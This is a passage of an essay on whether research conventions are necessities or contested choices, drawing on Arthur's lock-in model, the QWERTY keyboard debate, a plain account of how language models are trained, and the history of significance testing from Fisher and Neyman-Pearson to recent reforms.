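# Contested Choices Behind Deep Learning Conventions, and What They Mean for Alignment

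## Background: how a method becomes standard, and how language models are built

Every established field has conventions, or defaults, which are methods that its members use without arguing for them each time. Most statisticians fit a line to data by minimising the sum of the squared errors. Medical researchers assign patients to treatments at random. Companies that build AI assistants begin by training a network to predict text, much of it from the web. When everyone uses the same method, it may be because nothing else would have worked. It may also be that a rival method could have become standard instead, and that later generations learned the method without hearing about the dispute.

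The correct explanation for why a method became standard matters most when the method has drawbacks. The question therefore comes up in alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. If the usual way of building these systems makes alignment harder, developers have reason to find out whether another way would work.

A *necessity* is a method that any successful version of the field would have had to adopt. A *contested choice* is a convention that had a workable rival, defended by competent people, when the field adopted it. Some conventions may be neither. No one ever built a rival to them, so no one knows whether one would have worked.

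Whether a method had to become standard also depends on how specifically it is described, or its *level of description*. The economist W. Brian Arthur notes in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that the hands of some early clocks, such as the one of 1433 in Florence cathedral, ran anticlockwise, a practice that died out after about 1550. A town is easier to live in when its clocks all turn the same way, so some shared direction was probably bound to emerge, but nothing about telling the time required it to be clockwise. Similarly, learning from a great deal of text may be necessary for a machine that converses, but learning from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is a much more specific method and much less likely to be necessary. Two people can disagree for a long time about whether a method had to become standard when they are describing it at different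 levels.

### How an early lead can become permanent

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the standard model of how this happens. In the model, two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks one technology and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. But each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because experience improves it and skills and supporting equipment accumulate around it.

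Some small numbers show what happens. Suppose that adopters get 10 points from the technology that suits them and 5 from the other, plus 2 points for every earlier adopter of the one they choose. Someone who prefers B then faces these sums:

| Earlier adopters of A and B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 5 + 8 = 13 | 10 + 8 = 18 | B |
| 6 and 4 | 5 + 12 = 17 | 10 + 8 = 18 | B |
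| 7 and 4 | 5 + 14 = 19 | 10 + 8 = 18 | A |

At a lead of three, even the people who prefer B take A. That widens the lead, which gives the next such person a stronger reason to do the same, and from then on everybody chooses A. The general rule appears in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that works through the mathematics. People who prefer B switch once

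n_A − n_B > (b − a) / s

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, a and b are what A and B are worth to these people before anyone has adopted either, and s is the benefit that each adoption adds. Here that is (10 − 5) / 2, or 2.5, so a lead of three is enough.

Before that point, A's lead changes like a running score of coin tosses, rising by one when someone who prefers A arrives and falling by one when someone who prefers B does. The lead is certain to reach plus or minus three eventually, so one technology is certain to take over, and in this symmetrical example each has an even chance. This takes nine adopters on average. One time in four, the first three arrivals happen to share a preference and determine the outcome for everyone after them.

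This result depends on benefits that keep growing with adoption. If adoption makes no difference, people follow their tastes and the shares settle near half and half. If adoption makes a technology *less* attractive, as with hydroelectric power once the good dam sites have gone, newcomers tend to choose whichever option is behind, and both survive. Even growing benefits need not produce a single winner if they level off early enough. So the model implies only that, where benefits keep growing, knowing what people want and what the technologies can do is not enough to predict which one they will end up with. After the switch, a small subsidy to the loser achieves nothing, because the gap in value keeps widening. This is called *lock-in*, where the costs of switching keep a method in place whether or not it is the best.

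If use improves a method, then comparing a mature method with a neglected one cannot show which was better to begin with. Arthur discusses the petrol car, which competed with steam in the 1890s. On this account, one or two petrol designs that appeared between 1896 and 1898 were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day, large manufacturers switched to petrol, and decades of engineering followed. If so, petrol's later superiority was partly a result of its adoption. Arthur also cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam system could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. This is weak evidence that steam should have won, because it is a paper estimate for an engine that nobody had developed, but the point about comparing methods does not depend on it.

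### The typewriter keyboard and its critics

The example that made these ideas famous is the ordinary keyboard, named QWERTY after the first letters of its top row. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who began work on a typewriter in the 1860s. The machine's typebars, the metal arms that carried the letters, swung up from below and jammed when two moved in quick succession. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and the firearms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival machines soon appeared with other mechanisms and layouts, including an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rivals began to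 offer QWERTY as well.

David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was designed for Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Typists wanted to learn the layout that offices owned, and offices wanted machines that typists could use, so as more of either group adopted QWERTY, it became more attractive to the other. Because retraining typists was expensive and changing a machine's keys was becoming cheap, manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists, and the industry ended up with what David calls "standardization on the wrong system".

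As evidence for the word "wrong", David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard layout by August Dvorak, an education researcher at the University of Washington. The experiments had supposedly shown that retraining a typist on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) challenged that premise and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Their shorter article in Reason magazine, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes their search for the Navy report, a copy of which they eventually found. In the report, fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent, while eighteen who took further training on QWERTY gained 28 percent. But the report's compilers compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak group, while for the QWERTY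 group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who held the patent on his layout, had reportedly run the experiment as a naval officer.

In 1956, Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University ran a more careful trial of the layout for the General Services Administration, a US federal agency. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak's keyboard. After that they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. This is much better evidence than the Navy's, though the trial involved only twenty typists. The results can help an employer decide whether to retrain staff who already know QWERTY, which is a narrower question than people often use them to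 answer. They don't show which layout typing schools should have taught in 1890.

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that Sholes aimed to put side by side on the original typewriter only those typebars whose letters rarely follow one another in English. They report that typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, would use two neighbouring typebars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. On the machine it was made for, QWERTY was close to the best layout available. The reason for it weakened when typewriters changed after 1900 and does not apply to computers at all, but the layout stayed. Galbraith and Kay attribute this to merit, since the alternatives offer a minor gain at best. A believer in path dependence could answer that switching costs would block just such a minor gain.

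David's mechanism seems to hold up better than his verdict. Compatibility and habit do help explain why a keyboard layout outlives its original purpose, but there is very little evidence for the large, avoidable loss that made the story famous. Whether the convention was necessary also depends on how specifically it is described. A shared layout within each country was almost necessary, but the exact order of the letters could vary, since France uses a variant that begins AZERTY and Germany one that begins QWERTZ.

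### Harmless, regrettable or avoidable

Five years after their reply to David, Liebowitz and Margolis complained in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that writers on the subject had treated three different claims as one. They distinguished the claims as three degrees of path dependence and illustrated each with the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Beta.

In first-degree path dependence the early choice has lasting effects and does no harm. If VHS and Beta were equally good, chance may have picked the winner, but nobody lost by it. Second-degree path dependence is regrettable only in hindsight: Beta turns out to have been better, in ways that nobody could have known when buyers were choosing. Third-degree path dependence is harmful though avoidable. Either people knew enough at the time to choose better and failed to, perhaps because each buyer privately preferred Beta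 without knowing that the others did too, or people know now that a switch would repay its costs and still do not make it. (The actual history, on their telling, fits none of the unhappy versions. VHS won because its larger cassette held longer recordings, which buyers wanted.)

Liebowitz and Margolis think the third degree is rare. Arthur's 1989 article has a table where the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, although B's value rises faster as more people adopt it. On one reading of the table, B is better for everyone once more than thirty people use it, but adopters who look only at their own immediate return keep choosing A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that this is an avoidable mistake only if somebody knows what is in the table, and that anybody who knows it can make money from it. An owner of B could pay early adopters to start and recover the cost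 from later ones. They calculate that with a hundred expected adopters, B's owner could afford to spend up to 2,090 on such payments and A's owner only 1,450, so the better technology should win the bidding.

This argument is good for commercial products but weaker for research methods, such as statistical procedures, which usually have no owner who would profit from paying a generation of scientists to try a different one. Arthur's original model assumed technologies that are open to all and that no one can price or promote, which fits a published method better than a video recorder. AI is a mixed case, because the ideas are often public while firms own the chips, the data and the finished systems.

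Distinguishing the three degrees also helps us avoid concluding that a convention was a mistake just because it was a contested choice. The rival may have been equally good, or better in a way that nobody could have seen.

### Could a successful science have looked different?

Philosophers of science have asked a similar question about knowledge. In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, Hacking (2000) asks whether, if the results of an investigation are correct, any other successful investigation of roughly the same subject would have to contain the same results, at least implicitly. *Inevitabilists* say it would, and *contingentists* say it would not. In *State of the field*, a survey of this debate, Kinzel names the physicist Steven Weinberg as the typical inevitabilist, since he held that physics would arrive at the same final theory from any cultural starting point.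 The standard contingentist example is Andrew Pickering, a historian of physics who argued that the twentieth century could have produced an equally successful physics without quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons.

Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, explains that Hacking's own view lies between these. History determines which questions scientists find worth asking, but once they have asked a question and found a satisfactory answer, that answer is inevitable in a meaningful sense. Hacking also noticed that an inevitabilist can easily cheat by insisting that a "successful" alternative science must ask the same questions, with the same instruments and starting assumptions. The alternative will then reach the same results, but only because it is no longer a different science.

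Contingentists have a matching trick, which is to describe any achievement in such detail, down to the notation and the names, that it could of course have been otherwise. Martin proposes asking *what* is contingent, and on what, rather than *how much* of science is contingent. That is good advice for conventions. The useful level of description is one at which a rival convention would have changed what practitioners do or build.

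Kinzel doubts that historical evidence can settle the philosophical debate, since either side can explain away the other's cases. Alternatives to a method are easier to test than alternatives to a theory. Nobody can rerun twentieth-century physics to see how it would have developed without the idea of quarks, but a statistician can apply two procedures to the same data in an afternoon, and a laboratory with enough computing power can train two models that differ in a single respect.

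### Five questions to put to a convention

The economics and the philosophy together suggest what one would need to know about a convention before calling it a choice or a necessity:

1. Was there a workable rival?
2. Who defended it?
3. What decided the matter?
4. Has the rival since been tested on equal terms?
5. What would switching cost now?

However many faults a standard method has, its adoption was contested only if a rival was workable with the tools of the time. A method that needed computers, for example, was not a workable rival in 1900.

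Asking who defended an alternative at the time guards against hindsight, because decades later it is easy to invent an option that people should have considered. If competent people argued for the alternative with the same knowledge as their colleagues, the choice was really open. Their arguments also help distinguish second-degree from third-degree path dependence, because they are evidence of what the field could have known.

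If a method became standard because it did better in fair trials across many settings, that is evidence that it was necessary. Winning because of a convenient calculation, a popular textbook or the hardware available at the time is evidence that it was a choice. That evidence is not conclusive, because a method can win for a bad reason and still be the best one.

The history of the petrol engine shows why methods should be tested on equal terms. A fair test gives both methods similar data, similar computing power and, hardest of all, similar effort at improvement. Such tests are rare because few people want to spend years refining the less successful method. A rival that nobody has tested this way has been neither ruled out nor shown to work, though its supporters sometimes forget that it is unproven.

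Switching cost is what a field or laboratory would lose in tools, skills, data and comparability by changing its method. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) describes how these costs build up in research. Graduate students spend years mastering existing methods, reviewers trained in those methods judge the alternatives, and funders want preliminary results that only an established approach can easily supply. Mabrok also concludes that much better frameworks almost certainly exist out of reach. That does not follow from the costs alone, because training, reviewing and funding would favor an established method in the same way if it really were the best. Switching costs can explain how a convention could survive without being the best, and we can use them to judge whether changing it would be worthwhile.

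### How a language model is made

Several of the contested AI conventions are steps in building a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and AI agents. The core of a language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

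The weights begin as random numbers. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage, adjusts them by training the network to predict text. A program feeds the network passages from an enormous collection of text and compares its predictions with the tokens that come next. It then changes each weight slightly to make the correct token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, and a good deal of what people call reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. The result is still a text predictor, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

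*Midtraining* is a shorter stage that continues the same task on selected documents. Developers use it to give extra weight to material they care about, such as mathematics, computer code or very long texts.

*Post-training* covers the later stages, which turn the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses, each response is scored, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An automatic check can score the answer to a mathematics problem or a piece of code. No such check exists for qualities such as helpfulness or tact, so developers have commonly used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the score comes from a reward model, a second model fitted to people's judgments about which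 of two answers is better. Many current systems also write a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that comes before the final answer.

Developers use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to check whether any of this has worked. They use the scores to compare their models with other companies' models and to decide which data to keep and which changes to adopt. Techniques that raise the scores tend to spread more easily than techniques whose advantages no benchmark measures.

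Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so a developer who changes pretraining has to repeat every later stage. The order in which a single model is trained on its data can also have lasting effects. The software, chips, datasets and benchmarks have also developed together, much as typists and typewriters did. A new method for one part of the process has to fit the existing versions of all the other parts, or its inventors have to rebuild those too.

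## Significance testing: two rival theories merged into one procedure

When researchers find a difference between two groups, they want to know whether chance alone could easily have produced it. In the social and biomedical sciences, they usually check with a significance test. They assume that there is no real difference, calculate how often chance would then produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and call the result "statistically significant" if the answer is below 5 percent. Students generally learn this as one settled method, but it combines parts of two rival theories, one from Ronald Fisher and the other from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The two sides attacked each other for more than twenty years. Bayesian statisticians offered another approach, which Fisher and Neyman both rejected.

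To see how the theories differ, suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, gets 60 heads, and wants to know whether the coin is fair.

### Fisher: one hypothesis and a measure of evidence

Fisher worked at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, and wrote for biologists with small samples. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), he complained that existing methods, which assumed enormous samples, were like shooting at a sparrow with a cannon and missing.

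A test of Fisher's type starts from a single *null hypothesis*, here that the coin is fair. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the actual one. For the coin, that means 60 or more heads or, since a bias could go either way, 40 or fewer:

p = 2 × [C(100,60) + C(100,61) + … + C(100,100)] / 2^100 ≈ 0.057

where C(100,k) is the number of sequences of 100 tosses that contain exactly k heads, and 2^100 is the number of possible sequences.

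The p-value of 5.7 percent is the probability of getting data at least this extreme if the coin is fair. It is not the probability that the coin is fair given the data. That probability also depends on how common biased coins are, which we can't learn from these tosses.

Adding up 41 terms by hand is tedious, so people used the normal curve instead. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Sixty heads is two standard deviations from the average, and the curve gives a p-value of 0.046. The result is significant at the 5 percent level by this common shortcut, but not by the exact sum. The curve treats whole numbers of heads as a continuous scale. Measuring from 59.5 rather than 60 corrects for this and brings the p-value back to 0.057.

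Fisher chose the 5 percent level for convenience. He noted that the normal curve reaches .05 at 1.96 standard deviations, "or nearly 2", found this a convenient limit, and rounded it to two. Sixty heads is exactly on the rounded limit and slightly beyond the unrounded one.

In *Mindless statistics*, Gigerenzer (2004), a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, describes how Fisher changed his position on the 5 percent level. In 1935 Fisher called it "usual and convenient" and said that experimenters were prepared to ignore results that failed to reach it. By 1956 he thought that no scientist used a fixed level in all circumstances, and that a researcher should report the exact p-value and weigh it with everything else known about the problem. The older Fisher would not have cared much which side of 5 percent a p-value fell on. In his view, a large p-value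 gives the researcher no grounds for rejecting the null hypothesis, but does not establish it either.

### Neyman and Pearson: two hypotheses and a rule

Pearson, at University College London, and Neyman, then a lecturer in Warsaw, wanted to know what makes one test better than another. An improbable result cannot by itself discredit a hypothesis, because almost any result is improbable if described in enough detail. Even the most likely number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, 50, comes up only 8 percent of the time.

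Suppose a researcher declares a coin unfair whenever it lands heads exactly 55 times in 100 tosses. A fair coin does this 4.85 percent of the time, so the rule keeps false positives below 5 percent. But a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time does it only 4.78 percent of the time, so the rule is slightly more likely to call a fair coin unfair than this biased one. The researcher can't see this flaw by considering the null hypothesis alone, without specifying what else might be true.

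Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, therefore put an alternative hypothesis beside the null. The investigator can then make two errors. A false alarm (or Type I error) is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and a miss (Type II error) is failing to reject it when the alternative is true. The *power* of a test is its probability of avoiding a miss. The investigator sets the false-alarm rate before collecting data and chooses the test with the greatest power at that rate. When both hypotheses are exact, the best test rejects the null if

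P(data | alternative) / P(data | null) ≥ k

where k is just large enough to keep false alarms within the chosen limit. For a 60 percent coin against a fair one, each additional head multiplies this ratio by 1.5, so the best test rejects when there are many heads. The odd rule about 55 heads drops out.

Neyman and Pearson doubted that any test based on probability could by itself provide valuable evidence about one particular hypothesis. They offered "rules to govern our behaviour" which would ensure that people who followed them were not wrong too often in the long run. They left investigators to balance the risk of rejecting a true hypothesis against the risk of accepting a false one, rather than prescribing a 5 percent threshold. They compared this to a court's decision, where the right balance between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty depends on the penalty and on the danger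 from released criminals.

Suppose the person with the coin accepts a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent and wants to detect a bias in either direction. The rule is to reject fairness after 61 or more heads in 100 tosses, or 39 or fewer, which a fair coin produces 3.5 percent of the time. Moving the limits to 60 and 40 would raise this to 5.7 percent, so 60 heads is not enough to reject fairness. But the test's power against a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time is only 46 percent, so the experiment was more likely than not to miss such a coin. Tossing the coin about 200 times would have raised the power to roughly 79 percent.

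If the experimenter had cared only about a bias towards heads, the limit would have been 59, with a false-alarm rate of 4.4 percent and a power of 62 percent, so 60 heads would have led to rejection. This is why the theory requires the experimenter to choose which bias to test for in advance. Someone who waits to see which way the coin leans and then tests only for a bias in that direction will wrongly call a fair coin biased 8.9 percent of the time, while claiming an error rate below 5 percent.

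### The Bayesian answer

Unlike Fisher and Neyman, Bayesians give each hypothesis a probability before the experiment and then use the data to update it. In 1925 Fisher wrote that this approach, then known as inverse probability, "is founded upon an error, and must be wholly rejected". The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys nevertheless built a full system of Bayesian tests and published it in 1939 as *Theory of Probability*.

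The *Bayes factor* is the ratio of the observed data's probabilities under two hypotheses. A fair coin tossed 100 times has a 0.0108 probability of landing heads exactly 60 times. For a biased coin, the probability depends on how large the bias might be. If every rate of heads from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, then all 101 possible counts are equally likely, and 60 heads has probability 1/101, or 0.0099. The Bayes factor is then 0.0108 / 0.0099, or about 1.1 in favour of the fair coin. Someone who started with even odds would now put the probability of fairness at 52 percent. If the biased coin instead has a 60 percent chance of heads on each toss, 60 heads has probability 0.0812, and the Bayes factor is 7.5 in favour of bias.

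| Method | Alternative to a fair coin | Result for 60 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher, exact sum | None | p = 0.057 |
| Fisher, simple normal curve | None | p = 0.046 |
| Neyman-Pearson, 5 percent | Bias in either direction | Do not reject; power 46 percent |
| Neyman-Pearson, 5 percent | Bias towards heads | Reject; power 62 percent |
| Bayes factor | Any rate, all equally likely | 1.1 to 1 for the fair coin |
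| Bayes factor | Exactly 60 percent heads | 7.5 to 1 for the biased coin |

(Both power figures are for a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time.)

Critics of the Bayesian method object that it depends heavily on the alternative and the starting odds, which two honest people may set differently. Jeffreys objected to p-values because they take account of results that never happened. The sum for the coin includes the probability of 75 heads, which nobody saw. Neyman would have answered that it must, because a rule's error rate depends on what the rule prescribes for every possible result.

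### The exchange of 1955 and 1956

*Neyman's Statistical Philosophy* (1995), by Neyman's former student Lehmann, describes how the public quarrel began. In December 1934 Fisher read a paper on inference to the Royal Statistical Society, and several members attacked it ferociously. Neyman began with compliments, then asked whether statistics could do without likelihood, Fisher's central concept. Relations between the two men broke down soon afterwards.

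Twenty years later, in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), Fisher attacked three phrases he associated with the other school: "repeated sampling from the same population", "errors of the second kind" and "inductive behavior". Factory inspectors who test batch after batch of the same product can sensibly ask how often their rule will fail, but in Fisher's view a scientist does not repeat one experiment indefinitely and wants to learn from the one at hand. He added that no one can calculate the rate of errors of the second kind from the null hypothesis alone. Gigerenzer recounts that Fisher also compared Neyman's outlook to Soviet research under a five-year plan, and to an American tendency to confuse drawing correct conclusions with speeding up production.

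In *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality*, Pearson (1955) replied that no Russian ideas had descended on British soil and that the "original heresy" was his own. In *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, Neyman (1956) agreed that the null hypothesis alone does not determine the rate of misses, and said that this was why a properly stated problem must include alternatives. He also attacked Fisher's "fiducial" method, which was supposed to yield probabilities for unknown quantities without Bayesian starting odds. If a random quantity has an even chance of being negative and turns out to be 1.72, it is a mistake to say that 1.72 has an even chance of being negative. Neyman thought that fiducial arguments repeated this mistake in a less obvious form.

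The most practical part of his reply concerned field trials. Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates had recommended experiments that test several treatments at once, such as nitrogen and phosphate, sometimes with three or fewer repetitions of each combination. They first tested whether one treatment changed the effect of another. If that test was not significant, they reported the average effect of each treatment, as though there were no interaction. But Neyman had shown in 1935 that with three repetitions, the first test could miss real interactions, making seriously misleading results far more frequent than the significance level suggested. He was pleased to note that Fisher later considered using six repetitions.

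Neyman was clearly right on that point, since a researcher who ignores power will sometimes treat a weak experiment as proof that there is no effect. Fisher had the stronger argument against Neyman's view that "accepting" a hypothesis means only deciding to act in a certain way and implies no belief. When Neyman and his colleagues tested in 1961 whether clusters of galaxies were stable, they reported "strong evidence" that some were not. Lehmann concludes that Neyman had taken his view too far, because it contradicted his own practice.

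### How the procedure hardened

Most working scientists needed a procedure they could follow, and Fisher's book gave them one, with printed tables. A table with a row for each sample size and a column for each of a few probabilities let a researcher see at a glance whether a result passed .05 or .01. Calculation was laborious at the time, so this was much quicker than finding the exact p-value. In a passage quoted in American Scientist's *In Defense of R. A. Fisher*, Fisher wrote that "we shall not often be astray" with a conventional line at .05.

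Yates (1951), in *The Influence of Statistical Methods for Research Workers on the Development*, wrote that there had been "a complete revolution" in the statistics of scientific research in the twenty-five years since Fisher's book was published. Yates was Fisher's loyal ally, but few people would dispute the size of the change.

Psychology adopted significance testing early. Science News' *How the strange idea of ‘statistical significance’ was born* dates the merger to between 1940 and 1955, when psychologists wanted an objective way to tell real findings from chance ones, partly to show educators that their field was useful. According to Gigerenzer, probably the most widely read textbook of the period was J. P. Guilford's, first published in 1942, which wrongly taught students that a test shows how probable the null hypothesis is. Later textbooks repeated the error and usually left out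 Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, or mentioned them only to acknowledge permission to reprint a table, so readers could not have known about the dispute.

Gigerenzer once asked the author of a successful statistics textbook why later editions had dropped a chapter on Bayesian statistics and the only sentence that mentioned rival theories. The author blamed colleagues who only wanted to publish, a university that counted publications, and a publisher that wanted a single procedure, and admitted to being a Bayesian at heart. This is one anonymous anecdote, but the incentives it describes are plausible.

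Editors then made the procedure nearly compulsory. Arthur Melton, who edited the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, said in 1962 that he wanted p-values below .01 and took a low p-value as a sign that a result would replicate. In 1974 the American Psychological Association's publication manual advised authors not to infer trends from results that narrowly missed significance. It told them to treat the results section "like an income tax return" and take what was coming to them. Some psychologists resisted. Followers of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner founded a journal for their own kind of experiment, and the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* was launched partly to escape compulsory testing.

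Psychologists adopted significance testing widely. *Publication Decisions and Their Possible Effects on Inferences Drawn from Tests of Significance* (Sterling, 1959) examined 362 research reports in four psychology journals. Of these, 294 used significance tests, and 286 of those rejected the null hypothesis. This 97 percent success rate suggests that journals were using significance as a condition of publication, since it cannot reflect how often psychologists' ideas were right. Significance testing later spread in medicine on a larger scale. *Evolution of Reporting P Values in the Biomedical Literature, 1990-2015* (Chavalarias et al., 2016) searched almost 13 million abstracts by computer. The share that reported a p-value rose from 7.3 percent in 1990 to 15.6 percent in 2014, and 96 percent of the abstracts and articles with p-values included at least one of .05 or lower.

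Significance testing became widespread, but many people who learned or taught it misunderstood p-values. In a German study that Gigerenzer describes, Haller and Krauss gave 113 psychology students and teachers six false statements about the meaning of p = 0.01. All 44 students believed at least one, as did 90 percent of the professors and lecturers and even 80 percent of those who taught statistics.

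### Hybrid, harmony or simply Fisher?

Gigerenzer attributes the confusion to how the procedure, which he calls the "null ritual", was put together. The researcher tests a null hypothesis of no difference without specifying an alternative, takes rejection at the 5 percent level as support for the research hypothesis, and does the same in every study. The single hypothesis comes from Fisher and the yes-or-no decision from Neyman and Pearson, but the habit of following the same steps in every study comes from neither theory.

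On this view, the mixture is incoherent because a p-value describes one set of data, while an error rate describes a rule chosen beforehand. A researcher who plans to test at 5 percent, finds p = 0.008 and reports "p < 0.01" as a 1 percent risk of error is mistaken, because the risk of a false alarm under the planned rule is still 5 percent. Gigerenzer also compares the researcher's mind to Freud's model, with Neyman and Pearson as a strict superego, Fisher as the ego that gets papers published, and the desire for probabilities of hypotheses as a Bayesian id. Haig (2016), in *Tests of Statistical Significance Made Sound*, accepts that the usual mixture is indefensible but points out that nobody has produced evidence that researchers' minds work like this.

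The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks the story of an inconsistent hybrid does harm because it discourages followers of each school from borrowing what is useful in the other. In her commentary on Pearson's reply, she attributes the quarrel more to the personal break between Fisher and Neyman than to any radical difference of method. Pearson complained in a 1974 letter that people had concentrated "to an absurd extent often" on the behavioural interpretation. Mayo (1992) argued that most criticism of Neyman and Pearson targets a mechanical accept-or-reject routine that Pearson never endorsed. Neyman and Pearson's 1933 article gives this some support, since it allows an investigator who does not reject a hypothesis to remain in doubt. The vocabulary was also looser than the textbooks' critics imply. In *Distinguishing tests of statistical hypotheses and tests of significance*, Mayo (2015) follows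 Neyman in using the title's two terms interchangeably.

Mayo proposes that data support a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a *severe* test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. This approach uses the actual result, as Fisher wanted, and considers alternatives, as Neyman and Pearson wanted. For example, one claim might be that the coin lands heads less than 70 percent of the time. If the true rate were 70 percent, the chance of more than 60 heads would be about 98 percent, so getting only 60 is good evidence for the claim. For the claim that the rate is below 60 percent, the corresponding chance is 46 percent, so the same result is poor evidence. The calculation is coherent and more informative than "not significant". Haig notes that Lehmann and the econometrician Aris Spanos also regard the two theories as complementary in practice.

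Mayo and Gigerenzer disagree less than their language suggests. Mayo shows that the two theories can be combined coherently. Gigerenzer objects that textbook writers combined them carelessly and hid that they had done so, so a coherent combination devised decades later does not refute his objection.

A third view is that no merger took place. *The Mythical Marriage of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson* (Schimmack, 2025) argues that psychologists adopted only Fisher's test. In this account, the fixed significance levels came from Fisher's tables. Textbook authors mentioned the risk of missing a real effect but never tied it to a specific alternative hypothesis, and researchers seldom used power to plan a study, even after Jacob Cohen urged them to in 1962. Journals published results with p-values below .05, and the rest went unpublished. A commenter on Schimmack's post objected that psychology departments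 do teach alternative hypotheses, though usually only vague ones such as "there is a difference".

Schimmack's post came from a long discussion with ChatGPT and contains no new data, but older evidence supports the same conclusion. In 1974 Spielman observed in *The Logic of Tests of Significance* that Neyman-Pearson theory was the official theory of testing, but most social scientists reasoned in Fisher's way. According to Haig, Halpin and Stam later found that six psychology textbooks from 1940 to 1960 drew on both schools in varying proportions, while the journal articles made almost no use of Neyman and Pearson. Cohen's 1962 survey found that the average study in one psychology journal had a 48 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which suggests that researchers were not following Neyman and Pearson when they designed experiments.

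So Gigerenzer seems to be right about the textbooks, and Schimmack mostly right about the laboratories. But "purely Fisher" needs a qualification. The practice resembles what Fisher recommended in 1925 and 1935, with 5 percent as a convenient line, but he explicitly disowned it in 1956.

### Attempts at reform

Geoffrey Loftus, who edited *Memory & Cognition* in the mid-1990s, asked authors to replace routine tests with graphs showing averages and their margins of error. Gigerenzer cites a study by Finch and colleagues, which found that 53 percent of articles relied only on the standard procedure under the previous editor, 32 percent under Loftus, and 55 percent by 2000, under a successor who did not continue the policy. Loftus estimated that he had requested about 300 confidence intervals and had calculated about 100 of them himself, because many authors did not know how.

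A *confidence interval* is a range of values calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated proportion of cases, usually 95 percent. Neyman introduced it in the 1930s. For the coin, the exact interval runs from 49.7 to 69.7 percent heads, which just includes a fair coin but also some very unfair ones. *The Earth Is Round* (Cohen, 1994) recommended reporting such intervals and relying on replication. Cohen admitted that none of this was original, and critics had been making similar points since at least the 1960s.

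The pressure increased after 2011, when psychologists repeated well-known experiments and often failed to get the published results. In 2015 the editors of *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned significance tests and confidence intervals from their journal. In *Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology After Their p-Value Ban*, Fricker and colleagues (2019) examined the 31 articles the journal published in the following year and found several authors claiming more than their data could support. Without a formal check, some were apparently treating differences that chance could explain as findings.

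The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values was milder. It warned that a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true and does not measure the size of an effect, and that nobody should base a conclusion only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Two different proposals followed. Benjamin and 71 co-authors, in *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018), wanted to keep a threshold for claims of new discoveries but lower it to 0.005. They argued mainly on Bayesian grounds that a p-value of 0.05 corresponds, under their assumptions, to a Bayes factor of only about 2.5 to 3.4 against the null hypothesis, which is weak evidence for a discovery. The drawback is that a lower threshold reduces power. With 100 tosses, it would require 65 heads, and the chance of detecting a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time would fall from 46 percent to 18. The proposal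 accepts this loss and calls for samples about 70 percent larger.

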